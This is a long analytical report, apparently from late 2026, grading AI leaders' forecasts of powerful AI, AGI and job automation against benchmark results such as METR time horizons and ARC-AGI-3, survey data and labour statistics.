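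On the resulting path, AI first makes a lab's software engineers faster, then replaces them, and then takes over the rest of AI research. The much faster research then gives AI the skills it still lacks. In the table, a speed-up of 3 means that AI is as valuable to the lab as making its research engineers three times as fast at everything they do.

| Month | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do alone |
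|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Most tasks of many months, and 90% of tasks that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | Not needed | All or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not needed | All or virtually all AI research |
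| March 2027 | Not needed | Everything in Amodei's definition |

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three to four times slower. He thought the end of 2026 would look like what the path projected for March, with engineers sped up 1.75 times and AI completing tasks nearly a day long.

The path is Greenblatt's reconstruction, and Anthropic never endorsed it. AI progress could fall behind the path and Amodei's forecast could still prove right if a breakthrough came late. But Greenblatt assumed fairly smooth progress, which Amodei's appeal to scaling laws also implies, so the path is a reasonable substitute for the milestones Anthropic didn't give.

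### What METR's time horizons can measure

The longest-running evidence on task length comes from METR. It gives models a set of mostly software tasks, notes how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve to the success rate:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

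Greenblatt read the trend as implying that, by the end of 2026, the best models would have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached both levels more than seven months early. METR added it to its chart on 8 May, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Greenblatt was not the only forecaster to misjudge the pace of AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier prediction of a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had a horizon of about 12 hours.

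METR reports "at least 16 hours" because it considers longer measurements with its current tasks unreliable. The set contains few very long tasks, and for many of them METR has only estimated how long a person would take. When a model solves nearly every task, its time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, depends on a few hard tasks and on how the curve is extended beyond them. The choice of method also affects results below 16 hours, and a correction in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

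METR described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, and it seems to have published no time horizon for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The best-known measure of AI autonomy therefore provides almost no evidence about the second half of 2026, when Greenblatt's path becomes steep.

To meet the path's milestones, a model's time horizon would have to double about once a month between March and September. Greenblatt guessed that ordinary engineering tasks inside a lab are harder for AI than METR's tasks, and that a model's horizon on them is about half as long. If so, Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon becomes 8 hours, or one working day, which is what the path requires for March. The September milestone is four months of work, or about 640 hours, which is more than six doublings from 8. METR estimated that horizons have doubled every three months since 2024, and Greenblatt had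 expected a doubling every five and a half months.

Reliability is a bigger problem than task length. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the curve gives β ≈ 0.84, and the model would complete 90% of tasks only when they take a person about an hour and a quarter or less. If the true horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the 90% horizon is even shorter. By September, the path has AI completing 90% of tasks that take a person weeks.

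### Where 2026 matched the path

By spring, AI was speeding up engineering almost as much as Anthropic's forecast required, which was a factor of 1.8 in March. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 at the start of the year and 1.6 by early April. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Greenblatt raised his guess for engineering to about 1.75 in another Redwood Research post. He had expected that level at the end of the year, so by his own estimates progress was about eight months ahead of his forecast.

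But these are guesses, and other people's varied widely. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the coding speedup at a factor of 2. He used 1.04 as a rough lower limit, from a METR study that found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought those results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup. These estimates range from well below the path's starting point to somewhere between its June and September milestones.

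The autumn is harder to judge because nobody has published a careful estimate of the same quantity. METR's November findings allow an indirect one. Its central guesses imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In April, Greenblatt had proposed a rough formula linking that kind of figure to how much faster the staff work:

speed-up in AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

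L is the factor by which the staff speed up. He thought that about two-thirds of AI progress came from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. For progress to speed up by a factor of 1.7, L must be about 3.7, which is between the path's June and September milestones.

The constants are uncertain. Greenblatt also considered exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and those give 2.8 and 11. Even so, the path's fivefold speed-up may have been close. Greenblatt chose the path's figures to match what he thought Anthropic expected, rather than his own expectations.

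AI's ability to work alone fell far short of the forecast in 2026. The path had AI completing most tasks that take many months by September, but in October OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI is a different company, and Anthropic hasn't published success rates by task length, but it is hard to believe that the gap between the two labs is that large. The December milestone has also been missed, or will be within weeks, since Anthropic's engineers still direct and review Claude's work.

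On Greenblatt's path, engineers become faster because AI takes over longer and longer projects. At Anthropic, they seem to have become faster mostly by using AI as a very fast assistant. Engineers directing AI this way may keep up a high speed for some time, but the last three steps of the path all require AI to work without human direction.

### Months of work, if the answer is easy to check

AI did keep up on one kind of task, large software projects whose results are easy to check. In April, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) described systems completing projects that would take a person months or years. Greenblatt had built some of these systems. On two projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work with little help, though the code was poor.

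It works because the AI can write its own tests. The AI makes a change, runs the tests, keeps what helps and repeats, so a bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons on such tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected them to be 4 times as long, and wrote that this was one of the key things he had gotten wrong.

Whether this amounts to months of autonomous work is open to dispute. In the discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a reader suggested measuring how long each person would need to stay on the project if a huge team of newcomers did it in relays. Someone could fix one failing test and leave without understanding the whole program. By that measure, the horizon might be only a few days. Greenblatt mostly agreed, but said an AI that could match such a team, with a week for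 each member, might still speed up AI research a great deal.

Claude wrote a compiler almost entirely by itself, which Greenblatt considered about a year's work for one person. A critic in the same discussion put it at a month or more and complained that the compiler was over 100,000 times slower than a real one. Greenblatt replied that nobody had designed it to be fast. But in the path he describes, AI rebuilds the Rust compiler in late 2026 with similar performance to the original, and he considers speed the hardest part.

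Another reader noticed that Greenblatt's 50% and 90% reliability horizons were much further apart than a constant risk of failure would imply. If every hour of a project carried the same small risk, the 50% horizon would be about 6.6 times the 90% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9). Greenblatt expected a 50% horizon of years or decades and a 90% horizon of hours or days. The likely explanation, which he accepted, is that some projects contain a step that needs an idea or good judgment, and the AI gets stuck there even if the rest is easy.

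Research has many such steps. When Greenblatt gave his system an AI research problem that others had already optimised well, it made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. It struggled to find good ideas and choose among them, which held it back. He thinks AI is at least several years from matching the best human researchers at using expensive experiments.

### Amodei's definition, clause by clause

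By early December 2026 one of Amodei's conditions looks close to satisfied, and the others range from partly satisfied to untested.

**Nobel level in most fields.** AI meets this standard in mathematics, at least for problems that people have already stated precisely, and arguably in programming. Biology is a much harder case because Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, rather than a tool that analyses data. The disputed enzyme falls far short of that. He estimates that about one discovery a year on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR drives most progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could multiply the rate by ten. But he stresses that cells grow at their own pace and that human trials take years, so even a real virtual biologist might have produced few results by July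 2027.

**Writing.** A novel can't be checked against a correct answer, and the essay doesn't specify who would judge one. Greenblatt's explanation of why AI judgment lags suggests that good fiction will come late. He thinks "taste" in areas where developers haven't trained a model heavily comes mainly from pretraining, which improves maybe two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss this year could mean faster progress in fiction, but a lower loss on computer code is weak evidence of better novels.

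The 2024 wording requires AI to use every interface a remote worker uses, including screen, mouse, video and internet, with more skill than the most capable people. The most impressive software results aren't evidence of this, because Greenblatt limits them to tasks an AI can do entirely through text commands, without vision or a mouse. Agents can use a browser and a virtual computer, but that is much less than using all these interfaces better than the best human.

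**Weeks of unaided work.** Greenblatt points out that working unaided for weeks could mean completing tasks that take a person weeks, or running alone for weeks. Agents are already close to running alone for that long, but running time is a poor test, since both of Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked alone for days and produced papers that the graders rejected. On tasks that take a person weeks, AI succeeds at large software projects with good tests and fails at most others. Amodei allows the system to ask for clarification "in the way a smart employee would", but Greenblatt had to give his system a different kind of help. He reminded it of its priorities and pushed it to continue because it tended to stop too early.

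Running millions of fast copies of a model is mostly a question of hardware, and it looks achievable. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. If a model with 500 billion active parameters ran at 20% efficiency in a data centre the size of Abilene, the site could produce about 400 million tokens a second (0.2 × 2 × 10²¹ / 10¹²). That is enough for four million copies writing 100 tokens a second each, about 30 times the speed of human speech. The model's size is an assumption, and long documents would reduce the total, but a figure in the millions is realistic. However, millions of copies of a system that fails most three-day research tasks would not amount to a country of geniuses.

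### What Greenblatt changed his mind about

Two of the arguments in Greenblatt's original case have held up poorly. He doubted that AI would speed up AI research much until it could do nearly all the engineering, and wrote that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is a similar speedup, while people still led most of the work. Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong about research speed.

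He had also thought it unlikely that each doubling of task length would soon take less time than the one before, but by April he believed this was already happening for software tasks that are easy to check. The idea behind the speed-up is that an AI that can notice and repair its own mistakes has no natural limit on how long it can keep working.

His other arguments still hold. AI tends to take more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them, and it must beat all of them to replace a lab's engineers. Full automation may also require many skills that most tasks don't need. He thought powerful AI could then take another one to four years after engineering was fully automated. He considered powerful AI by early 2027 less likely than not even if a lab automated all its engineering by the end of 2026, which no lab has reported doing.

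One reader of Amodei's 2025 essay argued that Anthropic itself could not believe the forecast, because it projected revenue of only $70 billion for 2028. Others replied that an earnings forecast can't account for a country of geniuses, and that companies prefer targets they can beat. These replies are fair, because a company can think it is probably right and still protect itself against being wrong, as the investor projections and Amodei's caution about buying computing power show.

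Greenblatt invited Anthropic to correct him if he had misread the forecast. Anthropic does not seem to have replied directly in public. Later statements by Amodei and Clark come closest to an answer, but neither of them has said that the 2025 forecast was wrong or that a new one has replaced it.

### How likely each side thinks it now

The forecast is open. Nobody at Anthropic has recently given a probability for early 2027, so the available figures are for related events.

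| Who | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | November 2025 | Powerful AI by early 2027 | 6% |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A country of geniuses within one to two years, perhaps three | About 50% |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | About 26% |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
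| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI, if scaling continues for a year or two | "Likely" |

Greenblatt and Amodei now disagree less because both have changed their forecasts. Greenblatt nearly doubled his estimate for the end of 2028, and Amodei's expected period now starts about when the period in the 2025 forecast ends. Their estimates for 2028 still differ by a factor of about two, but neither has given early 2027 a 50% chance this year.

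Greenblatt said in advance that he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to 15% if 2026 followed Anthropic's path, with engineers three times faster by June and AI usually completing multi-week tasks. Neither condition clearly held in June. He also wrote in April that a genuine fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff would halve his median estimate of the time until "parity", from about five years to two and a half. Parity is the point at which a lab would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Anthropic may now be near that speed-up, but the halved estimate still puts parity in late 2028.

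Other labs look no closer. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026), Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon, the model it announced in September, has not reached the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. FutureSearch estimates a 31% chance that the company will report crossing one of them before the end of 2027.

Greenblatt's original estimate of 6% still seems about right for the July 2027 deadline. The evidence on research speed supports Anthropic's forecast more than it did before, but only seven months remain, and AI would have to go from failing most multi-day research tasks to running a whole research programme. The chance is lower under the 2024 definition, which includes writing novels.

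## Dates for artificial general intelligence from Musk, Altman and Hassabis

Amodei's definition of powerful AI is detailed enough to check clause by clause. Musk, Altman and Hassabis talk about AGI instead, and they don't mean the same thing by it. Musk has given the earliest dates but has barely defined the term. Altman now rejects the term, although OpenAI's president used it when the company launched a model in September 2026. Hassabis has the strictest definition, and he has brought his dates forward by several years in under a year.

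### Musk's forecasts and Grok 5

In March 2024, Musk wrote on X that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". He added that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than all humans combined, according to Inquirer's *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025* (2024). A month later, his guess for when AI would be smarter than any single human was the end of 2025, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*.

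Musk didn't define "smarter", but an AI smarter than every living person should at least match an average person at an unfamiliar puzzle. In July 2026, seven months after the deadline, OpenAI tested its new GPT-5.6 Sol model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The model scored 38.3% in the setup OpenAI preferred, while the company estimated that the average human tester scored 48% (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Musk's forecast missed on any broad reading of "smarter", and AI Forecast Ledger also rates it a miss.

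At an investor conference in November 2025, Musk said Grok 5 would come out in the first quarter of 2026 and might reach human-level intelligence, according to Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*. He also expected it to be the smartest AI in the world by a wide margin, on every measure. Basenor's *Is xAI Really 7 Months Behind?* (2026) gives his estimate of the chance that Grok 5 would be AGI as 10%, a forecast that almost no outcome could disprove.

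Grok 5's release date kept slipping. The original plan was the end of 2025, R&D World reports. By August 2026 the target was the end of 2026, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models. On 10 November, Musk said the model "should exceed" Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026).

| When the date was current | When Grok 5 was due | Longest wait implied |
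|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | End of 2025 | Depends on when Musk set it |
| November 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| August 2026 | End of 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| 10 November 2026 | January or February 2027, to beat Opus 5.5 | 3 months |

Late construction may explain why Grok 5 missed its first-quarter date. R&D World repeats rumours that the model would have six trillion parameters and train at Colossus 2 on more than 200,000 GPUs drawing about a gigawatt. Epoch estimates that the site was at about a quarter of a gigawatt in January. If the rumours were right, Musk promised the model before the site meant to train it was finished.

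His company, now called SpaceXAI, released smaller models in the meantime. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*, and Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. In a chart in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the new model scores 61 points on an index that combines nine benchmarks, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By its own figures, the company was close to the frontier that summer, even without Grok 5.

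Musk had also promised in June to release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year (Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla*, 2026). Grok 4.6 doesn't fit that description, because SpaceXAI says it builds on Grok 4.5 with a longer round of supplementary training. Grok 4.7 was the newest model in September. Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining by 10 November but was still in reinforcement learning. Musk blamed the delay on rewriting the company's training software in C and C++, according to Tesla Mag's *Grok 4.8 arrive cette semaine, annonce Elon Musk* (2026). He called the model "not yet incredible" and planned a gradual release to some users that week. SpaceXAI does not appear to have released Grok 5 by early December.

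Musk has also scaled back his claims for Grok 5. In November 2025 he said it would easily beat every other AI and might match a human mind. A year later he said it would beat one Anthropic model from September. Anthropic had announced two stronger models the day before.

### OpenAI's "AGI era"

Around 1 September 2026, Altman told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, however, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time. He thought "it might be about this model", Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. In a post quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Brockman was vaguer, saying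 it might be "this model, the last one, or the next one".

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no formal claim that Astra meets this definition. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests automation of multi-step workflows. A system with these scores is unlikely to outperform people at most paid work, although neither score is a comparison with people.

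The argument over Astra centred on ARC-AGI-3, which measures something quite different from paid work.

### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks, counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill people can, just as efficiently. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests a small part of that. The model enters a turn-based game it has never seen, without instructions, and has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. Factual knowledge helps little because the games rely only on very basic concepts.

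The score rewards efficiency as well as success, so a model that takes extra actions before finding the solution loses points. To set the baseline, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People can solve every game, but some testers failed and some needed many more actions than others, which is how the average tester could score only about 48%, by OpenAI's estimate.

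In the test, every company's models connect to the game through the same software, called the standard harness. After each action, the harness discards the model's private reasoning, so the model keeps only the notes it wrote down. In July, OpenAI objected that this made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted older moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

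ARC Prize later added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use the memory features its developer built. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results from both harnesses on games it has not published.

| Harness | What Astra keeps between actions | Best score | Range across six reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Its own notes | 62.7% | 17.5% to 62.7% |
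| Provider Adapter | Its private reasoning, with summaries of older material | 99.9% | 96.7% to 99.9% |

With its memory intact, Astra solved nearly everything even at the lowest reasoning setting, but without it the model didn't come close at any setting. Most of its errors in the standard test therefore seem to come from losing its earlier reasoning.

### Whether 99.9% means the test is finished

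OpenAI's launch announcement claims that Astra reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9% (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), which is true of one harness. Many outlets compared that score with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage did this too, and says the proper comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. That is still an eightfold gain between two models released about two months apart.

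Both setups are reasonable. The Provider Adapter is closer to how humans played the games, because they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. It is also closer to how OpenAI's customers use its models. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Live Science reports that some researchers attribute Astra's score to heavy prompt optimization, but ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions only memory.

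ARC Prize warned when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. After Astra's results, the foundation repeated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could solve. Learning an unfamiliar game efficiently was supposed to be a human advantage, so this result is better evidence of general ability than another high score in mathematics or coding.

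Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a regular critic of such claims, complained in reply that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus applied a ten-point definition of AGI to Astra and found that Astra met one or two of the points, according to Business Today.

When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, OpenAI's staff described it more modestly. Altman called the new models "very smart" but said they needed work to become "nice to work with". Noam Brown said that Astra surpassed top human intelligence "in some domains", a claim supported by its performance in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. Few people would say that such a model meets Hassabis's definition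 of general intelligence.

### Hassabis's shrinking range

In December 2025 Hassabis said that AGI, which he takes to mean the full range of human cognition, could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By May 2026 he suggested about 2030, or possibly sooner. In October he expected it within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in a profile for The Wall Street Journal's magazine, republished as Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

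He based his caution on specific gaps, which he listed in an April interview. A model's underlying knowledge stays fixed after training, whereas people keep learning from experience. Models also lose track of information over long tasks and make basic logical mistakes in between solving very hard problems. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 fell by more than a third when it lost its earlier reasoning, which is a small example of the memory problem. The Provider Adapter works around this loss within one game, but the model still doesn't learn permanently from playing.

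Tom's Guide attributes part of Hassabis's growing confidence to progress with agents, which he has described as a practice run for AGI. He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, which is a reason to discount the newest dates slightly. His incentives have also changed a little. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that he became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chairman of DeepMind in a reshuffle Alphabet announced in August, and that he no longer runs the lab day to day.

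### Which dates are getting closer

A forecast can slip every year and still be getting closer, if it slips by less than the time that has passed. The test is how far the date moves for each year that goes by:

months moved per year = 12 × (months the date moved ÷ months between the two forecasts)

A value of 12 means that the predicted event stays equally far away as time passes. The event gets further away if the value is higher and closer if it is lower. A negative value means that the forecaster has moved the date earlier.

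| Forecast | Compared statements | Date moved | Months moved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, human-level AI or better | April 2024 and November 2025 | About 3 months later | 2 |
| Musk, Grok 5 | November 2025 and August 2026 | 9 months later | 12 |
| Musk, Grok 5 | November 2025 and November 2026 | 9 to 10 months later | 9 to 10 |
| Hassabis, earliest date | December 2025 and October 2026 | 26 months earlier | −31 |
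| Hassabis, latest date | December 2025 and October 2026 | 74 months earlier | −89 |

Grok 5 came no closer for most of 2026. It has come closer only since August, and only if beating Opus 5.5 counts as the same milestone. Musk's forecast of human-level AI is less stable than it looks. Between the two statements, his confidence fell from "probably" to about one in ten, and he lowered the standard from smarter than any human to roughly as smart as a human.

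Hassabis's figures probably exaggerate how much he changed his mind. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about his earlier estimates, which are also hard to reconcile with each other. At Davos in January he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, yet Hindustan Times reported his more realistic range as five to ten years, which would begin in 2031. If the 50% estimate is the better guide, and the 50% point now falls in the middle of his two-to-three-year range, his central date moved from the end of 2030 to about spring 2029. That is still a large change, a shift of 20 months in the space of nine.

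### Definitions and expectations

A few weeks after Brockman dated AGI to about September 2026, Hassabis dated it to 2028 or 2029. They may only be defining AGI differently. Both could accept every published result for Astra and expect the same progress over the next three years, while Brockman applies the term to a system that Hassabis considers incomplete. Huang and Marcus reached opposite conclusions about the same model in the same week, which is hard to explain unless their definitions differ too.

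Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would be "smarter than any single human" by the end of 2025 was wrong under any sensible meaning of the phrase, so his mistake was to expect progress too soon. Hassabis defined artificial general intelligence in much the same way in January and October, so his dates must have changed because he now expects the missing abilities sooner.

When Hassabis and Amodei met at Davos, they disagreed mostly about expectations, and their disagreement has since narrowed. Amodei's June essay pointed to powerful AI between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and Hassabis's range now begins in October 2028. The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions, because Hassabis includes working robotics and Amodei doesn't require a physical body.

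| Statement | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk: Grok 5 released | End of March 2026 | Missed |
| Musk: a chance that Grok 5 is AGI | When Grok 5 appears | Not gradable: no definition, and only a 10% chance |
| Musk: a model trained from scratch every month | End of 2026 | Missed, judging by the numbered Grok releases |
| Musk: Grok 5 better than Opus 5.5 | January to February 2027 | Open |
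| Musk: AI smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | Open |
| Brockman: AGI created with Astra or thereabouts | About September 2026 | Not gradable: no definition offered with the claim |
| Hassabis: even odds of AGI | 2030 | Open |
| Hassabis: AGI in two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Open |

The table has no row for Altman because his statements this autumn were about the term "artificial general intelligence" and gave no date. The dates he has given are for the automated researcher.

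Hassabis has proposed a test that could help to grade his forecast. A developer would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Exame describes another version, with knowledge up to 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Success would be very convincing, because the system would have to produce a theory that was not in its training data. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and a system might fail for lack of data.

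## Promises about AI workers, office jobs and robots

Unlike promises that a model will prove a theorem or win a puzzle game, promises about jobs come true only if employers buy the system, find work it can do and reorganise everyone else's work around it. The heads of AI companies have still put dates on such promises. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made the boldest one.

| Speaker | When | Promise | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
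|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Not gradable because of "may", but the change in output had not happened |
| Zuckerberg | January 2025 | Meta and others will "probably" have an AI that works as "a sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | Partly met |
| Amodei | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open |
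| Altman | June 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world "may" arrive | End of 2027 | Open, though "may" rules out a miss |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI will fully automate "most" office tasks | February to August 2027 | Open, likely to be missed |

### Agents and engineers in 2025

OpenAI believed that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections*. Kevin Weil, then the company's product chief, gave humbler examples of what they would do, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms, as Newport recalls in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*

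That July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a general-purpose agent that could build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party. According to The Information, it peaked at about four million paying users a week around its launch and fell below one million within months. OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it, and four million was about 0.6%. The company also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. One person who knew the project said people weren't sure what to do with an agent that could use a browser.

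AI Forecast Ledger grades Altman's forecast as missed. That seems a little harsh for the first half of the forecast, since coding agents were doing real work by the end of 2025, but right for the second half. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents reported any effect of AI on their organisation's operating profit (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Only about 6% both attributed at least 5% of profits to AI and called its effect significant.

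Zuckerberg's forecast was about what AI could do, so it didn't depend on how many firms would use it. Axios reported that he made it on Joe Rogan's podcast and added that such systems would eventually reduce the need for human programmers. In September 2025 he described an agent that had improved parts of Facebook's algorithm. He said in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* that some of its changes would have earned a mid-level engineer a promotion, though the percentage was still low.

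An AI that occasionally matches a mid-level engineer's best work is still some way from being equivalent to one. That autumn, Anthropic's employees said Claude made them 20% to 40% faster. Giving each of them a competent extra engineer would have added much more.

### More agents, but no more profit

McKinsey repeated its survey between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, meaning they had gone beyond experiments and pilots. The share was 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations it stayed at about 22%.

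The share of all respondents who saw any effect on profit was 37%, down two points. McKinsey calls this unchanged, which is fair because the fall is within the sampling error of a survey this size. Agents spread quickly through large firms over the year, but the share of respondents who saw an effect on profit did not rise.

An organisation counts as scaling agents if it does so in a single department. In IT, the most common department for agents, only 12% of respondents were scaling them, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. A bank whose IT helpdesk relies on agents would be part of the 40%, but the savings might be too small for its finance director to notice.

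McKinsey's 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and over a third worked for very large organisations. They answered on behalf of their employers from their own knowledge, and some may not have known how AI had affected profits. Among those who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, but the US Census Bureau, which surveys American firms of all sizes, reports much lower figures. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Both surveys can be right, because most American firms are small and a simple share of firms counts each of them as much as a large company.

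### Half of entry-level office jobs

In his May 2025 warning to Axios, Amodei expected the job losses to come in technology, finance, law and consulting within one to five years. He also thought unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. The US rate was 4.2% in June 2026, just after the earliest date in his range. A rate of 10%, in a labour force of about 170 million, would mean roughly ten million more people out of work than in June 2026.

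Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, sees no sign of this yet. He compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment had not risen more in the first group, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why*. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so both could be right, but nearly all of the rise in unemployment would then have to happen in less than three years.

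The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no significant shift in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, or in how long people from jobs exposed to AI stay unemployed, as Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*. Technology companies had announced more than 115,000 layoffs by late May 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025. Several of them blamed AI, but the total is small next to the tens of millions of Americans who work in offices.

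Young workers are the exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists who study payroll records, published an update in August 2026 called *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* They found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. McCrory agrees that hiring of young people for these jobs has weakened.

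His unemployment comparison could easily miss this. Statisticians usually assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, and a graduate who never gets a first job in law or finance has no such occupation. The payroll records count people in work, so the count is lower when employers leave jobs unfilled.

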